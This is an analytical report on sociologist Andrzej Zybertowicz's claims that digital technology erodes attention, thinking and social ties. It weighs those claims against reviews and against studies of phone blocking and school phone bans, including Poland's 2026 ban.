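# Andrzej Zybertowicz on "cyber-barbarism" and the digital erosion of human capacities

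## Who is Andrzej Zybertowicz, and what does he mean by cyber-barbarism?

Andrzej Zybertowicz is a Polish sociologist who argues that digital technologies weaken people's attention, thinking and ties to one another. He has developed this argument, called the digital erosion thesis here, since 2015 in two books and in interviews, lectures and press columns. Because of it, he warns against the uncontrolled development of artificial intelligence and calls for a technological moratorium, a deliberate slowdown in introducing new technologies so that society has time to adapt. The Polish word *cyberbarbarzyństwo*, or cyber-barbarism, is a label for the decline he describes. Web searches under three spellings found no text in which he uses the word, but they did not cover the contents of his books or his subscriber-only columns, so this report cannot attribute a definition to him.

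Zybertowicz has long worked at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń. He trained in Poznań, where the historian Jerzy Topolski supervised his doctorate. Magala (2016), in *Im mądrzej, tym głupiej*, recalls attending the same doctoral classes, taught by members of the Poznań Methodological School, a circle of scholars concerned with the method of the sciences and humanities. Teologia Polityczna's *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce*, a notice of his 2022 book, lists him as a social adviser to Presidents Lech Kaczyński and Andrzej Duda, and in 2021 he was also advising the head of the National Security Bureau, the office that supports the president on defence. Rosińska (2023), reviewing the same book in *Wojna, której nie widać*, mentions his stories of office-holders so overloaded by the internet that they sometimes cannot take in what experts tell them.

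### The works, from 2015 to 2026

The first full statement is *Samobójstwo Oświecenia? Jak neuronauka i nowe technologie pustoszą ludzki świat* ("Suicide of the Enlightenment? How neuroscience and new technologies lay waste to the human world"), a 522-page book that the Kraków publisher Kasper released in 2015. Zybertowicz wrote it with Maciej Gurtowski, Katarzyna Tamborska, Mateusz Trawiński and Jan Waszewski. In an early passage quoted by Magala, he says that a process has begun which, in its milder form, may take away people's ability to understand their own fate. He calls this loss the suicide of the Enlightenment. In its extreme form, he says, the process may destroy humanity.

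Zybertowicz says that the book's 2015 analyses make a technological moratorium indispensable, and that innovation "must stop being our idol". He said this in *Ideologia liberalna wpadła w pułapkę utopijności*, an interview for the Polish magazine Teologia Polityczna ("Political Theology") in which he and Domarecki talk mostly about the troubles of liberal democracy.

In June 2021 Zybertowicz gave an interview to the Polish Press Agency (PAP), whose science service, Science in Poland, also published it in English as *Techno-enthusiasm is probably the most dangerous of modern ideologies, says sociologist* (2021). Techno-enthusiasm is his name for the belief that new technology is good by default and will repair whatever harm it does. He also chose a label for his own position in the interview.

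The second book, *Cyber kontra real. Cywilizacja w techno-pułapce* ("Cyber versus real. Civilisation in a techno-trap"), was published by Nowa Konfederacja in 2022. It is a book-length conversation with Jarema Piekutowski, also a sociologist, in a format Polish publishers call a river-interview. Readers had copies by late October, judging by a post reproduced in a review on the regional news site miedziowefakty.pl. The ten chapters run from techno-revolution and techno-work to techno-war and techno-hope. Piekutowski defends technology throughout, though Rosińska found that the warnings carried more weight.

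Zybertowicz has also taken his argument beyond universities and political magazines by giving lectures. In March 2025 he spoke in Skierniewice, a town in central Poland. In *Prof. Zybertowicz w Skierniewicach*, written for the local newspaper, Wójcik-Brzezińska (2025) described the talk as a warning that TikTok and computer games are bringing up the nation's children. The article's most dramatic lines, such as the one about algorithms stealing childhood, are the reporter's summary and therefore poor evidence for his exact wording.

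An essay from about the same time is a better guide because Zybertowicz wrote it himself. *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii*, published in the five-hundredth issue of Teologia Polityczna's weekly, sets out three scenarios for the century, all beginning in 2025. He also writes a column with Katarzyna Zybertowicz in the weekly *Sieci*. In their autumn 2026 column *Cyfrowa dżuma* ("Digital plague"), they compared the Black Death with the shock that poorly controlled AI might bring (Zybertowicz and Zybertowicz, 2026).

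Over these eleven years, Zybertowicz's main worry shifted from neuroscience and automation in 2015 to smartphones in 2021 and then to AI. He also became more confident. His 2015 book has a question mark in its title, and in it he describes a process that *may* rob people of understanding. In the later essay, he says the loss has already happened. He argues that information technologies have so degraded the infosphere, the whole environment of information in which people form their beliefs, that "as a civilisation we have lost the ability" to recognise and solve our own problems. He cites no measurement or event in the essay that would justify this greater certainty.

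### What "barbarism" would add to "harm"

The term "cyber-barbarism" would fit Zybertowicz's vocabulary. He sets "cyber" against "real" in the title of his second book, and in 2021 he was already calling the small group that controls digital technology "cyber-lords". That is a reason to look for the term in his writing, but it doesn't prove that he coined it.

It would also suit the content better than "harm" does, because Zybertowicz is describing damage to people's ability to notice that something is wrong. Someone who suffers an ordinary harm can usually notice it, complain and look for a remedy. He ranks the cognitive dimension above all others because it is, as he puts it, on a meta-level. In his view, people who perceive badly cannot diagnose new problems correctly, and undiagnosed problems stay unsolved. He also calls the digital revolution the first great historical upheaval that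 actively makes it harder for people to recognise its nature. That is a bold historical claim, and he does not support it by comparing the digital revolution with any earlier upheaval, such as printing or broadcasting.

The decline that Zybertowicz calls cyber-barbarism is moral as well as cognitive. He expects later generations, if there are any, to remember this century for "cognitive and moral blindness". According to a passage Rosińska quotes from the 2022 book, once people let themselves be made stupid, others can easily manipulate their moral instincts too.

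Zybertowicz's choice of the word "suicide" in 2015 suggests a society that keeps and even improves its machines while its members lose the faculties that built them, rather than one that falls to barbarians from outside. This is an established idea in social theory. Magala finds the book's criticism close to that of the Frankfurt School, the German circle around Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer. Adorno and Horkheimer opened their *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in the 1940s by asking why humanity was sinking into a new kind of barbarism instead of becoming truly human. Zybertowicz does use the image of outside invaders once, in the 2022 conversations, when he compares us to the Byzantines, who debated the sex of angels while Ottoman forces were breaking down the walls. He was criticizing the gender debate and the new rules of address it brings into daily life, but the image also fits his wider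 thesis, since the enemy outside gets in because the people inside are attending to the wrong thing.

Such people would mostly have lost things they inherited. In the 2015 book he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in holding that scientific reason grew out of culture and should not be used to redesign it from above. In 2022 he applied the same idea to religion. He calls himself a "Catholic agnostic", yet he credits Christianity with preserving the explicit and tacit knowledge of earlier religions and many generations. On this view, a broken habit or a dissolved parish is a serious loss because nobody designed it or knows how to build another.

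Here "barbarism" would also imply more than "harm" does, because calling something barbarous means judging it against a civilisation. Rosińska agrees with Zybertowicz that people must "civilise" the internet, but she asks which civilisation they want to keep. He answers that it is the Latin one, with its Christian foundations. In the same conversations he asks whether liberal democracy is in crisis because societies have passed the right level of ethnic, cultural and religious diversity. Psychologists can test the claim that phones damage concentration, and a reader can accept it without sharing his views on civilisation or diversity.

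His account of what has declined contains a tension, because if most people never had the capacity for critical thought, they cannot have lost it to the smartphone. Talking to Domarecki, he dismisses as utopian the liberal hope of educating almost everyone into citizens capable of critical, many-layered thought. He says that a large part of humanity, perhaps most of it, either lacks the genetic endowment for such thinking or lives in surroundings that do not reward it. He adds that the world was probably incomprehensible to most people in most ages, and that they got by on understanding the part they dealt with every day.

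The essay contains a possible answer to this difficulty, though he does not present it as one. He specifies that "we" have lost the ability to diagnose the state of civilisation at the level of institutions, while a few individuals can still do it. The decline would then be in parliaments, newspapers, universities and expert bodies, which once did some of the thinking on everyone's behalf. This is more plausible than a decline from a time when people in general were enlightened, but it is harder to test, because tests of individuals' attention or memory are little evidence of whether institutions can think. The exception for a few individuals is also self-serving for anyone who counts himself among them.

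A year after Zybertowicz's first book, the Polish cultural anthropologist Wojciech Józef Burszta published the article *Homo Barbarus w świecie algorytmów* ("Homo barbarus in the world of algorithms"). Burszta (2016) begins with the critic George Steiner's complaints about the instant sociology of the mass media and second-hand, parasitic participation in culture, and remarks that they now sound innocent. He is concerned with endless online talk in which hierarchy and authority have disappeared. The article's keywords include populist reason, culture wars and the human mass.

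Both men are concerned with public debate. Zybertowicz said in 2022 that political communication had come under "memocracy", or rule by memes, when rational analysis should govern it. But Burszta's barbarian belongs to the history of taste and public speech, and takes part in culture without deferring to anything in it. Zybertowicz worries more about power, specifically about who gains when a population can no longer see its own situation. There is no evidence that either borrowed from the other, and Burszta's title cannot serve as a source for what Zybertowicz would mean by *cyberbarbarzyństwo*.

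### Techno-sceptic or techno-realist?

People who write about Zybertowicz disagree over what to call him. In the 2021 interview he described himself as a techno-realist. He told Science in Poland that techno-sceptics want to fight technology, whereas he believes that "we must intelligently prevent the negative effects" of its uncontrolled development. A year later, the promotional text for *Cyber kontra real* announced a clash between "the techno-sceptic" Professor Zybertowicz and a moderate techno-enthusiast. A book built as a debate sells better with two opposed sides, and the text is partly playful. The endorsements printed by Teologia Polityczna include one from his son Jan, then about to leave school, who thought the book was all right on the whole but that his father did not understand everything.

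In her review, Rosińska rejects the label for a different reason. She calls his scepticism only apparent because, in the closing chapter, Zybertowicz places his hope in conscience, which he describes as a small diagnostic and warning machine built into the human mind. He thinks people may have put it to sleep but can wake it, which would give technology a chance of serving them well. She concludes that someone who believes this is better called an enthusiast of man than a sceptic of technology, and perhaps too great an enthusiast.

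Her argument shows that he trusts people, but someone can think well of the human conscience and still expect nothing good from new technology. The proposals he supports are better evidence for calling him a "realist". In 2021 he praised the American lawyer Frank Pasquale's laws of robotics, under which robots should support human work without displacing it and bots must identify themselves as machines. He also warned that mass layoffs could set off a revolt like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. He thought it would probably be stronger and that states should act early to prevent it. Even the most hopeful of his three scenarios for the century includes plenty of technology, such as gene therapy and corrected AI systems that help with long-range forecasts.

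The case for calling him a sceptic rests on his tone and his pessimism. He thinks that hopeful scenario is the least likely of the three. He told Domarecki that people must often regard innovation as a curse because it tears apart social bonds, and he wants there to be whole institutions and areas of life that stay offline on principle. According to the headline from Skierniewice, he urged his audience to cut off the oxygen to techno-enthusiasts. That language is combative, but it targets enthusiasts rather than machines, and Wójcik-Brzezińska also quotes him as conceding in the lecture that AI could be a tool of emancipation once people have regained power over the algorithms.

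"Techno-realist" describes Zybertowicz's position more fairly than "techno-sceptic", which he is not by his own 2021 definition. That position also commits him to explaining how the intelligent prevention would work. Rosińska, a sympathetic reader, found this explanation missing from the 2022 book and asked for a second volume with concrete steps for individuals and societies.

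## How does he say digital technology weakens attention, thinking and social ties?

Put in order, the pieces of Zybertowicz's argument come to five claims:

1. People take the smartphone for a tool and end up serving it without noticing.
2. Information overload, together with algorithms that amplify extreme messages, degrades the infosphere.
3. A society with a degraded infosphere can no longer diagnose its own problems, so the damage hides itself.
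4. Hyper-individualism, an extreme form of individualism that digital technology feeds, dissolves the ties people would need in order to respond together.
5. Techno-enthusiasm leads the people it harms to speed the process up.

Psychologists and political scientists could check much of this, but the claim that matters most to him, the loss of diagnosis, is the hardest to check.

### From tool to master

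In 2021 Zybertowicz told Science in Poland that people think of a smartphone as a tool but "become their smartphone's servant, failing to notice the reversal". He had earlier warned a cybersecurity forum in Kraków that AI was already doing harm through the apps taking over people's lives, and said that children should learn to ignore technology (Harris, 2017, *Humans must learn digital abstinence, to protect ourselves*).

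His reasoning comes from the 2015 book, where he called a networked computer the first tool more powerful than its user. He first concedes, following Hayek and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, that civilisation advances because people can rely on routines instead of working everything out for themselves. Magala compares this with the view of the British science writer Matt Ridley, who is delighted that millions of strangers can make a computer mouse together though none of them knows how to make one from start to finish. The same fact troubles Zybertowicz, because he thinks automation has begun to displace processes that people used to control consciously. He asks whether some kinds of thinking, or of contact between people, are the core of being human and so must never be automated.

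Magala is much more impressed by this part of the book than by its chapters on neuroscience. In those chapters, Zybertowicz and Waszewski suggest that neuromarketing, the use of brain research in selling, could programme artificial needs into people and so give someone control over large populations. Magala finds that they support this mainly with arguments about solidarity with other animals and the worth of moral traditions, and that Gurtowski's chapter offers no proof of it either. He suspects that Zybertowicz turned to automation because he too felt the neuroscience was not convincing enough.

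Researchers can measure how often people reach for a phone without meaning to and what that does to their concentration. "Servant" is an interpretation, and it makes more sense if the master is the company behind the app rather than the phone, which has no aims of its own. In the 2022 book, Zybertowicz says that Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Google make their money by keeping people in front of a screen for as long as possible. In his conversation with Domarecki, he similarly says that games and likes appeal to people by giving them a feeling of agency, even though the makers of the game have decided in advance what the player can do.

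In that same conversation, though, he describes technology since the internet as an "(almost?) independent" entity whose dynamics escape human understanding and control. This does not fit well with his picture of companies steering their users. He never quite chooses between the two views, and the bracketed question mark suggests he knows this. If companies are in charge, a law could make them stop, but if technology runs by itself, it is much less clear whom the law should address.

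### The water and the fish

The 2015 book uses an image from the journalist Grzegorz Górny to explain why one bad message matters less than the whole environment. People once fished for souls with a rod, by speaking to others directly. Print gave them a net, and electronic media change the water itself.

By 2022 he was arguing more specifically that platforms' algorithms promote brutal messages and public humiliations because these hold users' attention. He calls the result *infozgiełk*, an "info-din" in which people can no longer judge what is true. At the extreme, he says, polarisation destroys shared norms, and power goes to whoever is quickest to organise violence. Rosińska, who works on disinformation, accepts the link between platforms and polarisation and adds Russian influence operations to it. But she objects that he sees only two camps, the supporters of Poland's two main parties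 and their two television stations. People also split over vaccines, abortion, refugees and much else, including within each camp. She thinks this is more dangerous than a two-sided quarrel because people then find enemies inside their own group as well.

In his essay on the twenty-first century, Zybertowicz goes further. He writes that digital communication was supposed to improve the flow of information, speed up science, reduce inequality and ease social tensions, but that "from a structural point of view" it has done exactly the opposite. That is at least four factual claims, and he gives no figures for any of them. The promotional text that Teologia Polityczna printed for the 2022 book gives a competing list that includes falling world poverty and the spread of democracy. Zybertowicz also supplies a counterexample in the same book, where he says that after the deadly floods in Germany,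 Germans asked why they had no alerts like the ones Poland's government security centre sends out. Alerts that warn people before a flood improve the flow of information, so "exactly the opposite" is too strong, though a weaker claim about political argument online might hold.

### Damage that hides itself

The largest step in Zybertowicz's argument is from a noisy infosphere to a society that cannot diagnose its problems. His most developed example is Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to the passages Rosińska quotes, he thinks the West failed to act in time partly because its "structurally poisoned infosphere" kept it from seeing the situation clearly. He says that even people who did see it clearly could not build agreement with others, so the political will for bold moves never formed. He names two more causes, one economic and the other involving foreign agents and corruption.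 He then says that the war confirms his view of the internet as a barrier to knowledge.

Because the failure has three proposed causes, it does not show how much the infosphere contributed. Some institutions had also already made the diagnosis, as the American and British governments warned publicly of the attack for weeks before it came. Much of what Zybertowicz describes is a failure to agree and act on that diagnosis. Digital media may well make this serious problem worse, but democracies have had it for a long time. For example, doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, and governments took roughly half a century to start removing it.

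Rosińska finds it especially valuable that Zybertowicz considers what overload does to the analytical abilities of politicians, who make the decisions about war and peace. Writers on digital harm usually worry about voters or children and rarely ask this question. Zybertowicz's stories about distracted office-holders are only anecdotes, but he has worked close to such people, and researchers could study the problem he describes.

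### Loose ties and eager victims

Zybertowicz thinks digital technology also damages a society's ability to act together on a problem it has recognized. According to the 2022 book, people talk and meet less, so they get worse at reading each other's emotions. Their empathy then declines, and after that they find it hard to work in a group. Each step can be tested, and the whole sequence fails if any step is wrong.

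Digital technology has a less clear role in his account of hyper-individualism. He says that Western civilisation has entered "self-choking, self-expanding loops". In his account, modern capitalism spread individualism, mobility and the break-up of families left people feeling lost, and they are now offered still more individualism as a cure, with diversity as an idol. In the later essay he ties hyper-individualism to an "epidemic of despair". But capitalism, mobility and family breakdown all came before the smartphone, so by his own account digital technology joined a process that was already under way. Rosińska links digital technology to these problems more directly than he does in the passage she quotes. She sees depression as an illness of loneliness that social media help to create, and gives the dating app Tinder as an example of "fast food" relationships, which bring people together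 briefly and leave them with an endless illusion of choice.

Social ties matter politically because, as Zybertowicz told Science in Poland in 2021, no single person or country can cope with the digital revolution alone, and even a realistic solution needs a group with an interest in carrying it out. He has long looked to religion to hold such groups together. According to Magala's summary, one of the two main theses of the 2015 book is that a society needs religion to maintain its moral framework. In 2022 Zybertowicz said that people would come to feel that only communal reflexes could reverse the decline, and that these reflexes would need supernatural backing to last.

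Rosińska shares Zybertowicz's hope but sees a practical difficulty that he mostly passes over. A teenager whose parents take him off social media today loses his friends, because that is where they are. She compares this to banishment. If one family alone practises the "digital abstinence" Zybertowicz recommended in 2017, it gives up the ties it wanted to protect. She proposes that whole communities abstain together, with schools and a ready-made circle of peers, like the Christian settlements in Rod Dreher's book *The Benedict Option*.

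Zybertowicz expects automation to hit the middle class first, since most white-collar work can be turned into algorithms and only the most creative or best-connected will keep secure positions. Many techno-enthusiasts are themselves middle class, so in his view they are helping to abolish their own jobs. He thinks they also forget that every digital technology is dual-use, meaning that someone can turn it against its user or against society. For instance, people let apps read their sensitive data without considering how else someone could use it.

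Rosińska says that Zybertowicz's case against uncritical trust in technology cannot be dismissed. She also agrees that engineers often solve a narrow problem without asking how the solution will affect everything around it. But it is unclear whether enthusiasm for technology speeds up the harm. Companies compete and states arm themselves whether or not their customers and citizens are enthusiastic, and Zybertowicz offers no way to separate the effect of the ideology from the effect of this competition.

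### The pandemic as a test case

In the 2021 interview Zybertowicz applied much of this to Covid-19. He thought the digital revolution, and the greater mobility that came with it, had helped turn a regional epidemic quickly into a global one. He also thought that information overload, combined with extreme messages that algorithms reinforced, had intensified a "spiral of fear", which made people readier to believe conspiracy theories and less able to respond sensibly to a real threat. In his view, the many people who were convinced they could not have coped without remote work, online lessons and internet shopping were overlooking both effects.

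In Zybertowicz's account, people depend on their devices and feel grateful to them, the infosphere fills with frightening material, and people then misjudge the danger in front of them. Their enthusiasm for technology turns into what the technology critic Evgeny Morozov calls technological solutionism, the assumption that the right tool will fix any problem. Zybertowicz brings in individualism only afterwards, as a reason why cooperation is so difficult.

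The part about fear and conspiracy theories is the strongest, because researchers can compare what people saw online with what they believed and did. The part about mobility is weak, because influenza spread around the world in 1918 without digital technology, and the new virus travelled mostly by aeroplane. He also never weighs the harm done by online panic against the infections that remote work prevented for some people, which a fair account would have to do. The pandemic also weakens his claim that people are losing the ability to diagnose problems, since scientists identified the virus within weeks and had vaccines within a year. He could answer that a virus is a technical problem and that he means the ability to see where a civilisation is heading, which would meet the objection but make his claim much narrower.

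### Cyber-lords and everyone else

If nothing interrupts the process, Zybertowicz expects society to divide into castes, an idea he credits to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Billions of people would be permanently attached to their smartphones and immersed in "infotainment", perhaps soon in augmented reality as well. Above them, the "cyber-lords" would gather ever more wealth and influence. The castes would differ in knowledge as much as in money. Rosińska describes the few as sitting behind a one-way mirror, with so much information about everyone else that they can easily manage them, and she thinks it is fair to ask whether that is still democracy. Zybertowicz made a similar point in 2015, when he wrote that the heart of democracy's crisis might be that the "people" cannot control the "elites".

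Economists can measure how concentrated wealth and data have become, so this part of Zybertowicz's forecast does not depend on a theory of attention. His picture of the masses is more doubtful. People cannot leave a caste, and he does not show that this is true of people who watch a lot of videos. His two reviewers also give reasons to think the masses would be divided. Magala wanted the 2015 book to say more about Google's profiling, which he compares to dividing a population into gated estates, with search results that show investors shares to buy and football fans matches to watch. Together with Rosińska's many-sided polarisation, this suggests many small publics that hardly see one another, which might be even easier to rule than a single mass.

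### If society has gone blind, how can he see?

He replies by making an exception for a few individuals, which removes the contradiction. One person can notice something that a parliament has missed, and Zybertowicz's account of Ukraine explains why noticing it might change nothing.

It does not tell anyone else how to recognise the few. A conspiracy theorist also believes that official institutions are blind and that a small number of people can see, and from the outside the two positions look alike. A public test, such as a forecast that could turn out wrong, would separate them. Zybertowicz weakened his own case when he told Domarecki that he feared we have neither the research tools nor the theoretical models to say whether liberal democracy is going through a crisis or coming to an end, and that he knew of no researcher with a tested model for telling the two apart. If nobody can settle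 that question about one political system, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that a whole civilisation has lost its capacity for self-knowledge.

His own career also counts against the strong version of the claim, that institutions can no longer diagnose problems. Public institutions have employed him, made him an adviser and distributed his warnings, so they have not entirely lost that ability, even if they then ignore what he says. The claim would be easier to defend if he said that institutions now diagnose problems more slowly or less accurately than they used to, and compared some cases.

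### Is it a media panic?

Jastrzębski (2020), in *Cyberfobia i panika medialna* ("Cyberphobia and media panic"), raises a more general objection to many alarming books, including Manfred Spitzer's on "digital dementia" and Nicholas Carr's on what the internet does to the brain. He does not mention Zybertowicz in the text or the bibliography. He says such panics have returned with new inventions for at least a century, and that Plato was already complaining that writing would ruin people's memory. The internet may change the brain for the worse, but print may have done so too, before there were neurophysiologists to study it.

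People have raised many false alarms about new media. That history is a good reason for caution, because it lowers the odds that any particular alarm is true, but it doesn't prove Zybertowicz wrong. Jastrzębski compares cyberspace to a knife, which can cut bread or stab someone depending on who holds it. This comparison does little to weaken Zybertowicz's argument either, because a knife does not collect data on its owner or adjust itself to keep him using it.

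Zybertowicz writes that scholars could spend decades proving that media harm the young while others reasonably replied that the effects are weak or impossible to measure, and that a theory nobody can verify or falsify can be dismissed as unscientific. His own claim that the damage conceals itself is open to this objection, because complaints about phones would count as evidence of harm, while a lack of complaints would only show that the harm is well hidden. To answer it, he would need to describe a society that can still diagnose its problems, and accept that ours is one if it fits the description.

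Jastrzębski and Zybertowicz disagree less than the word "panic" suggests. Jastrzębski does not dispute the findings of psychologists and educators, and he accepts that fears for children may have some basis. He also says that cyberspace only appears to restore people's lost sense of agency, which is almost what Zybertowicz said about games and likes.

They disagree about whether the present is a break with the past, and Zybertowicz also disagrees with other techno-realists on this point. Rarot (2024), in *Technorealizm wobec społecznych konsekwencji techniki*, treats techno-realism as a middle way between enthusiasm and pessimism, and quotes an American manifesto from the late 1990s. Its signatories held that the current wave of technology, however powerful, continued earlier waves such as the car, the telephone and television, each of which had brought large benefits and considerable drawbacks.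 Zybertowicz shares their critical attitude but rejects the claim of continuity, because he holds that the nature of earlier upheavals was not hidden in this way.

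## What does research show about phones, AI tools and young people?

Zybertowicz made his most sweeping claims about young people in a lecture in Skierniewice on 12 March 2025, at the invitation of the member of parliament Paweł Sałek. According to Wójcik-Brzezińska, he argued that smartphones, TikTok and games take control of children's attention and displace the family, school and culture that used to pass on knowledge and values. He said young people build their identities from global subcultures and commercial models and drift away from the people around them. He also feared for Polish culture and asked, borrowing a line from the Romantic poet Adam Mickiewicz, whether the song would survive.

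The newspaper also quotes harsher words from him, that "children are no longer people" (*dzieci nie są już ludźmi*) but a product of corporate behavioural engineering. It reports that he called them "little devils" to convey how strongly algorithms act on them. A web search found no recording of the lecture, so the newspaper is the only source for these words, and its article is careless in places. In a note, the editor wrongly denies that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, has a Nobel Prize; he shared the chemistry prize in 2024. The article also repeats, without naming any study, that people now concentrate for eight seconds and a goldfish for nine. A 2015 Microsoft marketing report made that figure famous, and nobody has traced it to an experiment. It is unclear whether Zybertowicz used it himself.

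Zybertowicz's rhetoric includes claims that researchers can test. He says that phones weaken attention, that people who let algorithms decide for them lose the ability to think independently, and that screens replace real relationships.

### Two weeks without mobile internet

The best evidence on attention comes from a randomised trial reported in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (2025). Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues recruited 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and go online on a computer. One randomly chosen group blocked the internet for the first two weeks while the other used their phones as usual, and then the second group blocked it for the next two.

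To measure attention, the researchers gave everyone a five-minute test. Participants pressed a key whenever a picture of a city appeared and held back for the occasional mountain. Accuracy rose in each group after its two weeks offline and did not change in the second group while it waited. The gain was 0.23 on a scale that divides the average change by the spread of changes among participants. This is a small effect, though Castelo and colleagues compare it to undoing about ten years of age-related decline. Mental health improved by 0.56 on the same scale.

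The attention result rests on the 244 people who completed every test properly. They were adults, with an average age probably close to the whole sample's average of 32. They also knew what the study was about, and most of them already wanted to use their phones less. Expectations clearly affected some answers, because the waiting group reported fewer lapses of attention after two weeks in which nothing had changed. The picture test is harder to influence in this way, but the researchers could not explain the improvement it showed. None of the factors they examined (extra sleep, self-control, social contact and time spent offline) accounted for it.

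Zybertowicz says that people serve their phones without noticing, and the participants' behaviour gives this claim some support. All of them had agreed to the block, yet only about a quarter kept it on for at least ten of the fourteen days. However, their pay did not depend on keeping it on, and some may have needed a map or a banking app.

The recovery counts against his darker language. If adults who have carried smartphones for years concentrate better after two weeks, their phones were probably distracting them without destroying their ability to concentrate. The trial cannot show whether this also holds for someone who has had a phone since the age of eight.

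### Phone bans in English and American schools

Studies of school phone bans cover the right age group but test a weaker change, because pupils get their phones back when they go home. *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing* (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 30 English secondary schools. Twenty schools prohibited recreational phone use during the school day, and ten allowed it at least at certain times or in certain places.

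Pupils in the stricter schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours. But the groups did not differ clearly in phone use over a whole weekday or weekend day, or in sleep, exercise, classroom behaviour or attainment in English and maths. On a wellbeing scale from 14 to 70, pupils in the stricter schools scored half a point lower after adjustment, with a margin of error from about two points lower to one point higher. The researchers had set three points as the smallest difference that would matter, so a worthwhile average benefit is unlikely.

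The study does not rule out a benefit from restricting phones, because the schools chose their own policies and the researchers observed them during only one period. A school with more troubled pupils might be quicker to restrict phones, which would hide a benefit. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, also note that only about one in ten of the schools approached took part. They think bans might still help schools to function, and suggest that future studies look at bullying, concentration and school climate. Of the 20 restrictive schools, 16 only told pupils to keep their phones switched off in their bags.

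American researchers have since studied a much stricter method, in which pupils lock their phones in a pouch for the day. In *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared how schools changed after adopting pouches with how other schools changed over the same period, using phone location signals, test scores, surveys and the pouch manufacturer's sales records. The study covered more than 43,000 schools over three years, according to Zaske's (2026) summary for Stanford University.

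The pouches substantially reduced phone use. In the first year, though, disciplinary incidents rose and pupils felt worse. The discipline problems later faded and the effect on wellbeing became positive. Average test scores hardly changed. Allcott and colleagues found modest gains in high schools, especially in maths, and small losses in middle schools. They found little sign that pupils thought they were paying more attention in class, the result most relevant to Zybertowicz's claim. Pupils may judge their own attention badly, so a test like the one with cities and mountains would have been more convincing.

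*Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, November 2026) covers about 3.3 million pupils in 4,600 American schools. It found that phone pouches raised annual progress in maths and reading by about 0.01 standard deviations. In a ranking of a thousand pupils, that would lift someone in the middle by about four places. The researchers equate it with one or two extra weeks of teaching a year and consider it good value, since the gains could add up. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, reports that education researchers disagree about what such small numbers mean. The figures are similar, and the dispute is over whether gains of 0.01 a year will keep accumulating. Schools have not used pouches for long enough to settle that.

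Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025) reported on more encouraging research, which found higher test scores after a phone ban. The same article quotes Martin West, a Harvard education professor, who told a Senate committee that "we lack direct evidence of a causal link between smartphones and learning". He was nevertheless convinced that phones distract pupils and are a key driver of their mental health problems. That is a reasonable position for someone who has to advise on policy before the evidence is complete, but such convictions, though common on this subject, are not research findings.

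### Poland's ban

Since 1 September 2026, Poland has banned pupils in primary schools, which most children attend until about 15, from using phones, tablets, smartwatches or other devices that can communicate or record. The ban covers lessons, breaks and after-school clubs. According to the education ministry's guide for schools, *Szkoła podstawowa bez smartfonów*, a teacher can permit use for lessons, tests or urgent contact with parents, a head can permit it for medical and other special needs, and a pupil can always use a device to report an immediate danger. Schools decide how to enforce the rule, but they may not forbid pupils to bring a phone, and teachers may not take one by force.

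The Instytut Spraw Obywatelskich (Civil Affairs Institute), a campaigning foundation in Łódź, had pressed for such a law for years. In a July 2023 letter to the education minister, signed only by its president, Rafał Górski, the institute named Zybertowicz among the specialists who warn about smartphones (Instytut Spraw Obywatelskich, 2023). This is the only link found between him and the debate, and there is no evidence that he campaigned for the ban or commented on the bill. In the Skierniewice article, the reporter, not Zybertowicz, raises the idea of banning smartphones in schools.

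Instytut Spraw Obywatelskich's *„Ratuj dzieci”. List otwarty Instytutu do Minister Edukacji Barbary Nowackiej* (2024), an open letter to the next government, relied heavily on Manfred Spitzer and did not mention Zybertowicz. It cited a 2020 study that found less grey matter in the brains of people addicted to their phones. Such a difference cannot show whether the phone changed the brain or whether people with such brains are more prone to addiction. The letter also argued that a phone within sight makes it hard to concentrate even when nobody touches it. The evidence for this is mixed. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, a 2025 paper, lists experiments that confirmed the effect and others that found no effect or inconsistent results, while Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found it to be small but real.

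In a reply quoted by the Instytut Spraw Obywatelskich (2024) in June of that year, the ministry at first said that research did not seem to support a full ban in all schools, and that any ban should cover only the youngest pupils. Rzecznik Praw Dziecka, the children's ombudsman, told the ministry that there were no Polish findings on how screens affect pupils' daily life at school. In a March 2025 poll cited in the official reasons for the bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, 71% of respondents wanted the same smartphone rules in every school. In its guide, the ministry now says that a number of Polish and foreign studies show a strong negative influence on results, relationships and mental health.

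Professionals who follow the issue expect the school phone ban to have modest effects. Rzeczpospolita's *Zakaz używania smartfonów w szkołach nie wywoła trzęsienia ziemi* (2026) reported that about half of primary schools already banned phones in lessons and breaks, so for them the law mostly means new paperwork or tougher penalties. Its experts are largely market analysts, who were asked about phone sales and time online. The research firm Gemius expected children to spend half an hour less on their phones, but the English pupils made up for a similar reduction by using their phones more after school. Before the law, SOS dla Edukacji's *Telefony w szkołach*, a statement by a coalition of education groups, called for national guidelines instead of a central ban. Łukasiewicz – ITECH's *Smartfony w szkołach* (2025) asked whether a ban would solve the problem or merely distract from how toxic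 the internet often is for every age group.

The foreign studies also give reason to expect little from the Polish law. Schools can let pupils keep their phones in their backpacks, much as most of the restrictive English schools did without visible benefit. The law does not apply beyond primary school, whereas the modest gains that Allcott and colleagues found were in high schools. It also does not limit phone use outside school hours. According to Ministerstwo Edukacji Narodowej's *Jak chronić dzieci i wspierać rodziców oraz nauczycieli i szkoły* (2025), a third of primary pupils and 58% of older pupils spend more than four hours online on a school day.

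A better use of the ban would be to study its effects. In April 2025, the trade union federation Forum Związków Zawodowych proposed a three-year trial in *Apel o wprowadzenie od 1 września 2025 roku powszechnego zakazu używania smartfonów* (2025). Phones would return afterward if an evaluation showed that the ban had failed. The ministry's guide mentions no such evaluation. But half the schools are changing their rules and half were already strict, so researchers could compare the two groups over the next few years and supply some of the Polish evidence that the ombudsman found missing.

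### Thinking with an AI tool

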